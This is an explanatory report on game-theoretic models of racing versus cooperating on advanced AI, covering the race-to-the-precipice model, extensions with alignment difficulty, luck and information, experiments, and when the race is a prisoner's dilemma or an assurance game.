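# Racing or Cooperating on Advanced AI: How Alignment Difficulty and the Size of a Lead Decide Which Is Safer

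## The choice between racing and cooperating, and what it depends on

In an AI race, companies or states try to build highly capable AI before their rivals do, and take fewer precautions in order to finish sooner. Since 2013, economists, philosophers and AI researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out when such a race is worth running and when the competitors would do better to slow down together. The disaster they consider is the loss of human control over an advanced AI system, which would harm all sides, whoever built it. An AI race therefore differs from an ordinary contest, where one side's loss is the other's gain.

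People who fear disaster from AI can recommend opposite policies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely to stay ahead of China, partly for the sake of safety. He wrote that a "healthy lead" would let the leader "cash in" some of its margin and spend the time on alignment, the work of making an AI system act as its developers intend. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes that passage and rejects its conclusion. It argues that the race itself shortens the time for alignment work and draws resources away from it, and that a misaligned superintelligence could mean human extinction whichever country built it.

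A similar disagreement surfaced in late 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), who heads the AI developer Anthropic, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, although he wants the industry as a whole to slow down. He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible; he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, agrees that careless developers can make the risks much worse. But he considers even the standard of care that Anthropic wants others to copy "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think setting a good example justifies racing towards superintelligence. The two disagree about how far careful work can reduce the probability of disaster.

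### Terms and quantities

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, define racing by its motive. An actor races when its decisions about AI come mainly from the goal of being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. The formal models treat racing as a behaviour, in which an actor develops AI as fast as possible, with fewer precautions, to finish first. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), each of two firms chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race).

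Cooperation means that both sides slow down, pause or take full precautions. A unilateral pause is one side stopping alone, and its effect depends on which side stops. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger grows with the distance between the more capable firm and a safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research can currently handle. A pause by the laggard therefore doesn't change the danger. If the leader pauses, safety research narrows this distance, but only until the rival overtakes the leader. Even then, the pause doesn't end the danger at once, because systems already beyond the threshold stay dangerous until safety research reaches them.

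Alignment difficulty, h, is the probability of disaster if the builder takes no precautions. The safety level, s, runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (all available precautions). The racing risk, q, is the probability that AI built under race conditions ends in disaster, given the precautions its builders took. The simplest assumption is that risk falls in proportion to the safety level, so q = h(1 − s). If h is 40 per cent and the builders take half the available precautions, q is 20 per cent.

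The lead, Δ, is how far the front-runner's capability exceeds the next rival's. People who plan for safety usually convert it into time. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) ranks his plans by the time they allow for safety work: ten years under strong international cooperation, one to three years if the US government secures the lead, and two to nine months if a leading company has only its own head start to rely on.

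The choice also depends on the stakes. The prize is what a side gains by finishing first. Advocates of racing often have in mind a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological superiority large enough to dominate the world. Enmity, e, is how much a side loses when its rival succeeds safely, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (as bad as disaster). Anthropic, in its scenarios for 2028, insists that democracies rather than authoritarian regimes must lead in AI, which is a position on enmity as much as on the prize. High enmity makes people tolerate danger. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were to lag behind a rival.

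Finally, trust is the probability that a side assigns to its rival holding back as agreed. Amodei calls for a slowdown, but with a condition in place of trust. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he argues that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, and he backs limits on chip exports to China. A model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, summarised in the New Indian Express column *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, uses a different list of four parameters: the capability gap, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control (which may exceed the value of winning) and uncertainty about whether the prize exists at all.

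### Why precautions cost speed

A developer that spends three months testing a model could have spent them training the next one, and the staff and computers it assigns to safety research cannot raise capability at the same time. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) models this tradeoff as a race game in which safe work moves a company forward by 1.0 a round and unsafe work by 1.5. The race lasts nine rounds on average, so a company that always works safely covers 9 units in a typical race and one that never does covers 13.5. At the end, a company that worked unsafely has a chance of forfeiting everything it has earned. In the game this risk falls only on that company, whereas a real loss of control would wipe out the careful company's winnings too.

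Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing leaves safety researchers less time to study each generation of AI systems. If racing doubles the speed of development, for example, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation before developers replace it. They therefore know less when AI reaches each new level of capability than they otherwise would.

Advocates of racing have a serious reply, which the same authors set out. Alignment research may depend on progress at the frontier, because findings about weak systems may not carry over to strong ones, and because strong systems could do some of the research. If safety knowledge advances only when capability does, slowing down does little to improve safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, accepts that this argument held in the past but thinks it no longer does. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little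 sense, since studying the models of that time for alignment risks was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He says that current models are useful to study, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. On this view, how much a slowdown improves safety depends on when it happens.

Precautions also have diminishing returns. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sketches an extension in which the probability of getting alignment right is 1 − exp(−λ(k)τ), where τ is time, k is investment in safety research, and λ is a rate that rises with k, but more slowly as k grows. With an illustrative rate of 0.5 a year, two years of work give a 63 per cent chance of success. Two more years add only 23 percentage points, while a rival keeps gaining ground at the same pace.

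### Payoffs, best responses and equilibria

The payoff table below uses invented numbers to show what each side gets under every combination of choices. Sides A and B can each race or hold back. A side scores 100 if it builds AI first and safely, 40 if its rival does (an enmity of 0.6), and 0 in a disaster. Alignment difficulty, the risk of disaster with no precautions, is 40 per cent. If both sides hold back, they take every precaution and run no risk. If only one races, it is certain to finish first and has time for half the precautions, which leaves a 20 per cent risk. If both race, they have time for only a quarter of the precautions, which leaves a 30 per cent risk. When both make the same choice, each is equally likely to finish first.

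| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 70, B 70; disaster 0% | A 32, B 80; disaster 20% |
| **A races** | A 80, B 32; disaster 20% | A 49, B 49; disaster 30% |

The 49, for example, is a 70 per cent chance of avoiding disaster multiplied by 70, the average of 100 and 40.

A side's best response is the choice that gives it the most points, given what the other side does. If B holds back, A gets 80 by racing and 70 by holding back. If B races, A gets 49 by racing and 32 by holding back. Racing is A's best response either way, so it is a dominant strategy for A, and the same is true for B. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no side gains by changing its own choice alone. The only one in this table is for both sides to race, which gives each 49 points, although each would get 70 if both held back. Game theorists call this pattern a prisoner's dilemma.

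Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the case for racing with payoffs in the same order, 4, 3, 2 and 0, and caution that the numbers matter little beyond their order. They then lower the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of the dangers of a race, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because of doubts about a decisive advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer dominant, but this is true only of strict dominance. On the revised numbers, racing does as well as holding back against a restrained rival (3 in both cases) and better against a racing one (1 rather than 0). Racing is therefore still weakly dominant, and a side with any doubt that its rival will hold back would race. Their argument needs more than these two changes, and they go on to add further potential benefits of cooperation. A footnote gives another possible support for their argument, which is that disaster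 could be substantially worse than a rival's victory. That could push the value of mutual racing below 0.

The invented table changes in this way as alignment gets harder. If the difficulty rises from 40 to 80 per cent and everything else stays the same, racing while the rival holds back brings 60, less than the 70 from mutual restraint, but racing is still better against a rival that races (28 against 24). Each side does best by copying the other, so both holding back and both racing are equilibria. At a difficulty of 100 per cent, holding back is best whatever the rival does. Fudenberg and Koh find a similar progression in their much richer game, in which pacing means holding the frontier to the speed at which safety work advances. At low risk only racing is an equilibrium, at intermediate risk both racing and pacing are, and at high risk only pacing is.

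### Three questions

People who argue about racing often conflate what rivals will do if left alone, what is best for one side given the other's behaviour, and what minimises total risk.

At a difficulty of 40 per cent, rivals left alone will both race, and the total risk is 30 per cent. The total risk is lowest, at zero, when both hold back. If B will not stop racing, A could cut the total risk from 30 to 20 per cent by pausing alone, but its own payoff would fall from 49 to 32. An adviser to A could therefore favour racing while an adviser to humanity favours a pause, even if both read the table correctly.

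At 80 per cent, we cannot tell from the table alone what rivals will do, because there are two equilibria. Holding back is better for A than racing if A puts the probability that B will hold back above about 29 per cent. B's choice can also depend on A's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state that races gives its rival a reason to race, and they deny that the United States and China were already in a race to AGI when they wrote. They take no position on what a side should do if its rival were certain to race no matter what, which is the case that most worries advocates of racing, but they consider that condition unrealistic.

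*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates three reasons why the best choice for one developer differs from the safest one for everybody. The first is discounting, since a developer may value early profits over later ones. The second is the hazard externality, which is the danger a developer creates for others and leaves out of its decision. The third is the contest for the prize, in which a developer gains from beating a rival even where the world gains nothing from the change of winner. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, all that firms lose in a disaster is their own future profit. They note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the losses to society.

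Slowing down can raise the total risk if a less careful rival keeps going. Suppose a careful leader's AI would carry a 10 per cent risk of disaster, and the AI of a careless rival, bent on building, would carry 40 per cent. If the leader pauses alone and the rival finishes first, the total risk rises from 10 to 40 per cent. Amodei raises a similar concern when he says that not building AI may place it in the hands of authoritarian powers. But the 10 per cent figure holds only if the leader stays careful, and Rendall and colleagues argue that fear of a rival's decisive advantage could drive otherwise responsible developers to cut corners.

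### Difficulty and credence about difficulty

Alignment difficulty, h, is a fact about the technology. Nobody knows h, so people choose based on their credences, which are the probabilities they each give to claims about it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this difficulty an open and hotly disputed issue, and say there can be no decisive evidence about it until sufficiently capable systems exist.

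Amodei objects to talk of a fixed probability of disaster because, he says, the size of the risk depends on what developers and societies choose to do. In the notation above, this is a claim about s. It is compatible with any value of h, but it matters only if the available precautions lower q substantially, which is the point people disagree about most.

Suppose someone thinks the difficulty h in the invented table is equally likely to be 40 or 80 per cent. Racing against a restrained rival is then worth either 80 or 60 points, an average of 70, which is also the value of holding back. If she thought 40 per cent slightly more likely, racing would be the better choice, and if she thought 80 per cent slightly more likely, holding back would be. Two advisers with the same values and the same view of the rival can therefore recommend opposite policies because their probabilities differ by a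 few percentage points. Racing is also worth 70 points to someone certain that h is 60 per cent, but only the person who is unsure would expect to gain by learning the true difficulty. She would race if it was 40 per cent and hold back if it was 80, for an average of 75 points.

Rivals can also hold different beliefs about the danger, and an optimistic rival can wreck an agreement as surely as a hostile one. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* at first simply assumes these differences in belief. In its extension with safety investment, the risk itself differs between players, because those who invest unequally in safety face unequal chances of misalignment.

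Two intuitions guide much of this debate: a larger lead leaves room for caution, and harder alignment favours cooperation. A leader with a larger lead can use part of it to take precautions and still finish first. But a larger lead also makes victory more likely, which raises the reward for pressing on, and it may leave the laggard feeling that it has nothing to lose by being reckless. The second intuition holds in the invented table, but only because full precautions there remove all the risk. If alignment were so hard that even the best available precautions failed, slowing down and then building anyway would end in the same disaster, and cooperation would help only if it lasted until better precautions existed.

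## Why close rivals cut safety: the race-to-the-precipice model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the earliest models of an AI race and formalizes the intuition that a larger lead leaves room for caution. It models how many precautions competing teams would take if each wanted to build the first powerful AI. The paper first appeared as a technical report of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and *AI & Society* published it in 2016. In the version where teams know each other's strength, the leader takes precautions in proportion to its lead, so closely matched rivals take almost none.

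### The set-up

In the model, n teams compete. Each has a capability, c, which stands for its talent, money and other resources. Each team's c is an independent random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses its safety level, s, and the team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first.

The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster if it wins, so alignment difficulty is 100 per cent throughout. The losers' precautions don't affect the risk, because the losers never finish their AIs. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster.

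The score subtracts safety from capability, so both are measured in the same unit. One unit of capability is the progress a project gives up by taking full precautions, so a lead of 0.1 makes up for a tenth of that loss. If full precautions would delay a project by a year, a lead of 0.25 would be worth three months.

The parameter µ measures how much capability matters compared with skimping on safety. When µ is 2, the strongest possible team can take every precaution and still beat a team of capability 0.5 that takes none. When µ is close to 0, all teams are about equally capable, so the team that takes the fewest precautions wins. In the only equilibrium, every team then takes almost no precautions.

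### When every team knows every capability

Suppose the leader chooses safety level s. The runner-up starts Δ behind, so to win it must cut its own safety level below s − Δ. If it goes only just below, it wins and gets a payoff of about s − Δ, which is the probability that its AI works. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e), the probability that the leader's AI works multiplied by what a rival's success is worth. The runner-up is indifferent when these are equal:

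s − Δ = s(1 − e), which gives s = Δ/e.

In equilibrium, the leader's safety level is Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. If the leader took more precautions than this, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own precautions enough to win the race. If the leader took fewer, it would still win, but with a needlessly high risk of disaster. The runner-up cuts its safety level until it almost wins, and this threat stops the leader from taking more precautions.

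The leader takes full precautions only when its lead is at least as large as the enmity. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 1, it takes a tenth of the available precautions, and the probability of disaster is 90 per cent. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.5, it takes a fifth of them, and the probability is 80 per cent. If enmity stays at 0.5, a lead of 0.25 lowers the probability to 50 per cent, and a lead of 0.5 lowers it to zero.

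With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, both teams do worse by racing. The leader's expected payoff is 0.2 and the runner-up's is 0.1, compared with 1 and 0.5 if the runner-up stayed out of the race and the leader took every precaution. But the runner-up has no reason to stay out when the leader is that careful, because it could overtake while taking nearly 90 per cent of the precautions and expect a payoff of almost 0.9. At an enmity of 1, the race doesn't leave the runner-up any worse off, because the runner-up gets nothing whether the leader succeeds or causes a disaster.

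Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams could reach such an equilibrium gradually. One team cuts its precautions slightly, its rivals respond by cutting theirs, and this continues until no team gains by cutting further.

### When teams know less

The paper compares this case of public information with two others. In the no-information case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research when they wrote, since research groups knew their own staff and funding but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would work.

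A team in this position has a 1 in n chance of winning. Suppose every team takes safety level s, and one of them cuts its level by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s and losing is worth s(1 − e), so turning a loss into a win gains the team se. But with probability 1/n it would have won anyway, and then the cut only adds a risk of ε. The expected gain, εse/µ, equals the expected cost, ε/n, when s = µ/(en).

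In the private-information case, each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. The strongest team always wins in equilibrium, so a team's chance of winning is the chance that all the others are weaker. Weighing the gain from a small cut in safety against the added risk of disaster, as before, gives a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1). For two teams with an enmity of 1, this is half the team's capability.

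The overall risk in each case is an average over all the capabilities that chance might produce.

| What teams know | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en), if µ < en |
| Own capability, x | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)), if µ < en − e + 1 |
| All capabilities | Δ/e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)), if µ < e |

At larger values of µ, some or all winners take full precautions, and the risk formulas change. Without information, the risk is then zero. With private information, it is (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ). With public information, the formula in the table gains the term (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ).

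For two teams with an enmity of 1, the risks are as follows.

| µ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

The top row is easy to check. The average gap between two numbers picked at random between 0 and 1 is a third, so a leader with public information takes a third of the precautions on average. The larger of two such numbers averages two thirds, and a winner with private information takes half of that, also a third. Without information, both teams take half of the precautions.

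### Why information can raise the risk

A team that knows nothing cuts safety reluctantly, because it has a fair chance of winning anyway and would then have to live with the risk it took. A team that knows it is weak has less to lose. It will probably be beaten, so its low safety level will do no harm, and its best chance of winning is to cut further. A team that knows it is strong does not become more careful to the same degree. When µ and enmity are both 1, the strongest possible team takes half the precautions, the same as every team in the no-information case, and all weaker teams take fewer.

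Knowing a rival's capability creates a separate danger. When two teams can see that they are nearly level, each knows that a small cut in safety could decide the race. Two very capable teams would both be careful if each knew only its own capability, but they become reckless when they learn how close they are.

As µ grows, the risk falls faster with private information than with public information. With private information, a weak team can win only if all the other teams are weak too, and the probability of that falls in proportion to 1/µⁿ. With public information, two strong teams can be as close as two weak ones, and the probability of a close race falls only in proportion to 1/µ. In the table, when µ rises from 2 to 4, the risk with private information falls to a quarter of its earlier level, while the risk with public information falls only to slightly over half.

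Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning a harm that comes from true information. They suggest that teams should keep their capabilities secret when enmity is high or capability matters a great deal. But they also note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

### Enmity and the number of teams

Lower enmity never raises the risk in this model. With two teams and µ = 1, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk from 50 per cent to zero without information, from 67 to 56 per cent with private information, and from 67 to 42 per cent with public information.

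At this lower enmity, public information is safer than private information. A leader that sees a lead of at least 0.5 can now take every precaution without losing the race, and leads that large occur in a quarter of races. A team that knows only its own capability can never be sure that it is that far ahead. Whether openness about capabilities is dangerous therefore depends on how much the rivals mind losing to each other.

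Armstrong and colleagues propose reducing enmity through shared technology, joint projects and common aims. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a financial method to the same model. Firms pledge in advance to give away a share of any enormous profits from AI, so that losing the race is less bad for them. Suppose they pledge half, and regard the donated money as a loss 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. Their formula then multiplies enmity by 0.625. If enmity was 0.5, a leader with a lead of 0.1 would take 32 per cent of the precautions instead of 20 per cent. The pledge would bind only if every competitor signed it, and a winner might become powerful enough to break it.

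More teams usually make the race more dangerous. With µ and enmity both at 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 50 to 80 per cent without information, and from 67 to 83 per cent with private or public information. The exception is when information is private and capability matters a great deal. At an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams but about 1 per cent with five, because the winner among five teams is less likely to be weak. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge usually helps.

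A more recent economic model, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), supports this conclusion. In the model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spreading an industry's fixed resources over more firms shifts those resources towards speed, which raises the risk of disaster when AGI arrives. The extra risk comes from how firms divide their budgets, so the result doesn't depend on the rule that the highest score always wins.

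### Assumptions behind the results

The precipice model, like the invented payoff table, assumes that full precautions remove all risk. A leader that is far enough ahead takes those precautions and is perfectly safe, so competitive pressure from the rival is the only obstacle to safety.

The payoffs also capture only the ratio between two losses. Compared with winning, a disaster lowers a team's payoff by 1 and a rival's success lowers it by e, the team's enmity. Someone who believes that a disaster would be twenty times as bad as losing must therefore set enmity at 0.05, even if they regard the rival's victory as a catastrophe in its own right. A team with so little enmity takes full precautions at a lead of just 0.05. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer disaster to its rival's success.

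The model also assumes that teams can't agree to stop. Every team enters the race, chooses its safety level once, and builds its AI if it wins. The paper mentions agreements as a way out of this equilibrium but doesn't model them. The tables above therefore show the risks competitors would face if they had no means of cooperating, and don't show whether an agreement would hold. Later work allows both sides to hold back. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), for example, each side can choose a moratorium.

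### Adding alignment difficulty

Armstrong and colleagues do not vary alignment difficulty. The extension in this subsection is new to this report. It keeps their public-information case and changes only the probability of disaster, from 1 − s to h(1 − s).

The leader's AI now succeeds with probability 1 − h(1 − s). If the runner-up undercuts the leader by taking just under s − Δ, its AI succeeds with probability 1 − h(1 − s + Δ). The runner-up is indifferent when

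1 − h(1 − s + Δ) = (1 − e)(1 − h(1 − s)), which gives s = 1 − 1/h + Δ/e.

The leader can always set its safety level as high as its lead, Δ, because the runner-up cannot cut its own level below 0 and so cannot beat a leader whose level is Δ or less. The leader's safety level is therefore the larger of Δ and 1 − 1/h + Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. When h is 1, this is the original Δ/e.

At an enmity of 1, Δ is always the larger of the two, and the risk is h(1 − Δ), which rises steadily with difficulty. At lower enmity the pattern differs, as these figures for a lead of 0.2 show.

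| Difficulty, h | Risk at e = 1 | Leader's safety at e = 0.5 | Risk at e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 0.20 | 40% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 0.20 | 56% |
| 0.83 | 67% | 0.20 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 72% | 0.29 | 64% |
| 1 | 80% | 0.40 | 60% |

At an enmity of 0.5, the risk peaks at about 67 per cent, then falls as alignment becomes harder still. At a difficulty of 0.5, an AI built with no precautions still has an even chance of working. The runner-up would rather take that chance than lose, so the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. As difficulty rises towards 0.83, the runner-up remains willing to gamble and the leader's precautions stay the same, but each missing precaution becomes more dangerous.

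At 0.83 the gamble stops being worthwhile. With no precautions, the runner-up's AI would have about a 17 per cent chance of working. If the runner-up lets the leader win, the leader's AI has a 33 per cent chance of working, but that success is worth only half as much to the runner-up, so this option is also worth about 17 per cent. Beyond that point the runner-up will no longer give up all its precautions to win, so the leader can take more precautions without fear of being overtaken. These reduce the risk by more than the extra difficulty adds. A runner-up with an enmity of 1 never reaches this point, because any chance of its own success is better than a certain loss.

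Below the peak, the risk is the same at both levels of enmity. So when alignment is fairly easy, a modest improvement in relations doesn't reduce the risk. At a difficulty of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, enmity would have to fall below about 0.17 before the leader took any extra precautions.

A lead also reduces risk more when alignment is hard. At an enmity of 0.5, increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the risk by 5 percentage points if difficulty is 0.5, and by 20 points if difficulty is 1. With a lead of 0.6, however, easier alignment can increase the risk. At a difficulty of 1, the leader takes every precaution and there is no risk. At a difficulty of 0.5, the runner-up is willing to gamble, so the leader takes only 60 per cent of the precautions and the risk is 20 per cent.

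A similar rise and fall appears in an independent model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) on races between states. Two states learn about a technology over time, and each can deploy it early or wait. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, both states deploy the most powerful version they can as long as each attempt carries less than about a 17 per cent chance of disaster. Between 17 and 20 per cent, the state that is behind stops deploying until it catches up, and above 20 per cent the leader waits as well. The overall risk therefore drops at both thresholds. Higher enmity raises the peak and moves it to a greater level of danger, as in the extension above.

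Stafford and colleagues describe this as risk compensation, in which people use a technology more recklessly as it becomes safer. They conclude that a partial improvement in safety can increase the total risk if it leads rivals to deploy something they had considered too dangerous. Further improvement reduces the risk once the technology is safe enough that both sides would deploy it anyway. They add that researchers might sometimes do better to share safety results only after the results make a substantial difference.

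Both models assume that the rivals know how dangerous the technology is. Risk falls beyond the peak only because the runner-up is deterred, so a runner-up that wrongly believed alignment was easy would keep gambling.

### When luck matters

In the precipice model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small the margin, so a small cut in safety can decide a race between teams that are nearly level. Research is seldom so predictable, and *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) generalises the model to include luck.

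They replace the rule that the highest score wins with a probability. If A and B have scores k_A and k_B, A wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−m(k_A − k_B))),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. When m is 0, the winner is random. With an advantage of 0.1, A wins 62 per cent of the time if m is 5, 73 per cent if m is 10, and over 99 per cent if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety level approaches Δ/e, and the original model returns as a special case.

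More decisive races are generally more dangerous because cutting safety raises the chance of winning by more. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove this for two states with no information or with private information, unless the risk is already zero. For public information, they prove only that very decisive races are riskier than very indecisive ones. In their simulations, the risk rises sharply with decisiveness (m), then declines slightly once m exceeds about 20.

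Luck also changes the result about information. Having no information is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability, but whether public information is safer than private information now depends on m. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9 and µ = 1.44, public information is safer when m is below 6 and riskier when it is above 6.

In the model, openness lets rivals see how far apart they are. They compete less if the gap is large, but cut safety to get ahead if it is small. When luck plays a large part, a small cut in safety achieves little even in a close race, so openness does more good than harm. Close rivals who can see each other have the strongest reason to cut safety when luck plays almost no part.

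The advantage of secrecy in decisive races can be small. With the same enmity and µ, the original formulas, in which luck plays no part, give a risk of just under 50 per cent under both secrecy and openness. The warning against openness is therefore much less general than the 2013 paper's summary suggests. It applies when enmity is high, capability matters a good deal, and a small advantage nearly always wins.

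Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to increase as a technology matures, and illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments could forecast much more accurately when they would have a bomb. The United States then spent heavily on the project and went ahead with the first test, although Edward Teller, one of the project's physicists, had feared that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues infer from this history that openness is safer early in a race and secrecy is safer near its end.

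Their evidence on secrecy comes from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of intercontinental missiles, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States responded by building missiles quickly. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles to its own 40. By contrast, the launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957 was public proof of a small Soviet lead, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later.

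These cases fit the model but are weak tests of it. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate results they already had, and had to infer decisiveness from how confident people sounded at the time. The missile case also concerns the size of an arsenal, whereas the model is about precautions taken while building something new. The missile case does show that a state can race hard because it wrongly believes it is behind, a mistake that secrecy makes more likely.

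Secrecy looks even worse when rivals can respond to each other over time. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms choose when to stop advancing a dangerous technology, and they push it further when their information about their competitor is less timely.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. Teams may run dangerous tests before anyone has won, so a careless loser can cause a disaster too. All teams take fewer precautions as a result, because each bears the full burden of its own caution while part of the benefit depends on what its rival does. In the no-information case, a team may take as little as half the precautions it otherwise would if enmity is at its maximum and both sides' precautions count equally.

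### When a tie is safer than a gap

In the precipice model, the runner-up never wins when capabilities are public, so its willingness to take risks matters only because it pressures the leader to cut safety. If the runner-up can win by luck, its own risk-taking is also dangerous.

Stafford and colleagues model this case with two states that advance by chance through three levels of knowledge. At the highest level, the technology is perfectly safe. Before reaching it, a state can wait or deploy. A state at the middle level can choose a less powerful version that it understands better, while a state at the lowest level has only one version, which it barely understands. In one of their examples, the laggard has an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster if it tries to use that version. If it caught up first, it could deploy something equally powerful with a 1 per cent chance of disaster.

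The laggard gambles by deploying at once if it would lose enough from its rival's victory and its inferior technology is likely enough to succeed. The race is then more dangerous with a gap than with a tie. If either condition fails, the laggard holds back until it catches up, and a tie is more dangerous. When enmity is very low, neither side deploys until the technology is safe. According to the summary of *Safety Not Guaranteed* published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, the laggard likewise stays out unless it catches up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable.

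So a larger lead isn't always safer. Stafford and colleagues find that risk is often lowest when the laggard is so far behind that a gamble is pointless. Risk rises as the laggard begins to close the gap and, under high enmity, falls again when it draws level. These figures are also best cases, because where the model has several equilibria, the draft reports the least risky one, and real rivals might not settle on it.

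Some experimental evidence suggests that people take more risks when they are behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play a race in pairs. In each round, participants chose either safe development or faster, unsafe development, which increased their chance of a setback if they won or tied. Those who were behind tended to choose unsafe development more often than those who were ahead. However, the most reliable predictor was the opponent's last move, with participants more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had just done so.

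This evidence is tentative. Fernández Domingos and Han planned to test whether a higher maximum risk, or a participant's own attitude to risk, would change behaviour, and they found support for neither hypothesis. They looked at race position only afterwards. Its effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The effect also held mainly when both players had just chosen safe development. Being ahead did not make participants more cautious if their own last choice was unsafe.

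The setback in the experiment hurt only the player who took the risk, so participants never faced a disaster that would harm both sides. Their responses to an opponent's unsafe moves resemble the gradual ratchet Armstrong and colleagues described, but the experiment cannot show how far people would let it go if everyone's survival were at stake.

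## When the race is a prisoner's dilemma and when it is an assurance game

Whether rivals would keep an agreement to slow down depends on how each side ranks four outcomes: both hold back, both race, only it races, and only its rival races.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side most wants to race while its rival holds back. Mutual restraint comes second, mutual racing third, and holding back alone last. In an assurance game, the first two are swapped, so mutual restraint comes first. In both games, each side prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing, but will race if it expects its rival to. The games differ only in what a side does when it expects its rival to hold back. It races in a prisoner's dilemma but holds back too in an assurance game.

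*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 blog post by a philosophy teacher, illustrates both games with nuclear weapons. Suppose that a bomb costs 1 to build, and that a country with a bomb can take 2 from a rival without one. If only one country builds, it gains 1 and its rival loses 2. If both build, each loses 1, and if neither builds, nothing changes. Each country is better off building whether or not the other does, even though both would be better off if neither did, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

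Using the bombs, by contrast, is an assurance game if each country's arsenal can survive an attack, because neither country wants to strike unless it expects the other to. A country that strikes alone gets −2, because the other retaliates. If both strike, each gets −4. A country that holds its fire while the other strikes gets −5, because striking would have destroyed some of the attacker's weapons.

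### What an agreement needs

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by breaking an agreement even if it is certain that the other will keep it. The agreement therefore needs enforcement through penalties that make racing alone worse than mutual restraint. In an assurance game, a side breaks the agreement only if it fears that its rival will, so each side needs confidence that the other will comply. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly distinguish enforcement, which changes the payoffs for a side that breaks the agreement, from verification, which only provides information about whether it has.

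A penalty for racing can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. In the invented payoff table, at a difficulty of 40 per cent, racing alone brings a side 80 points and mutual restraint brings it 70. A penalty between 10 and 17 points would make this an assurance game. A penalty above 17 would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival did.

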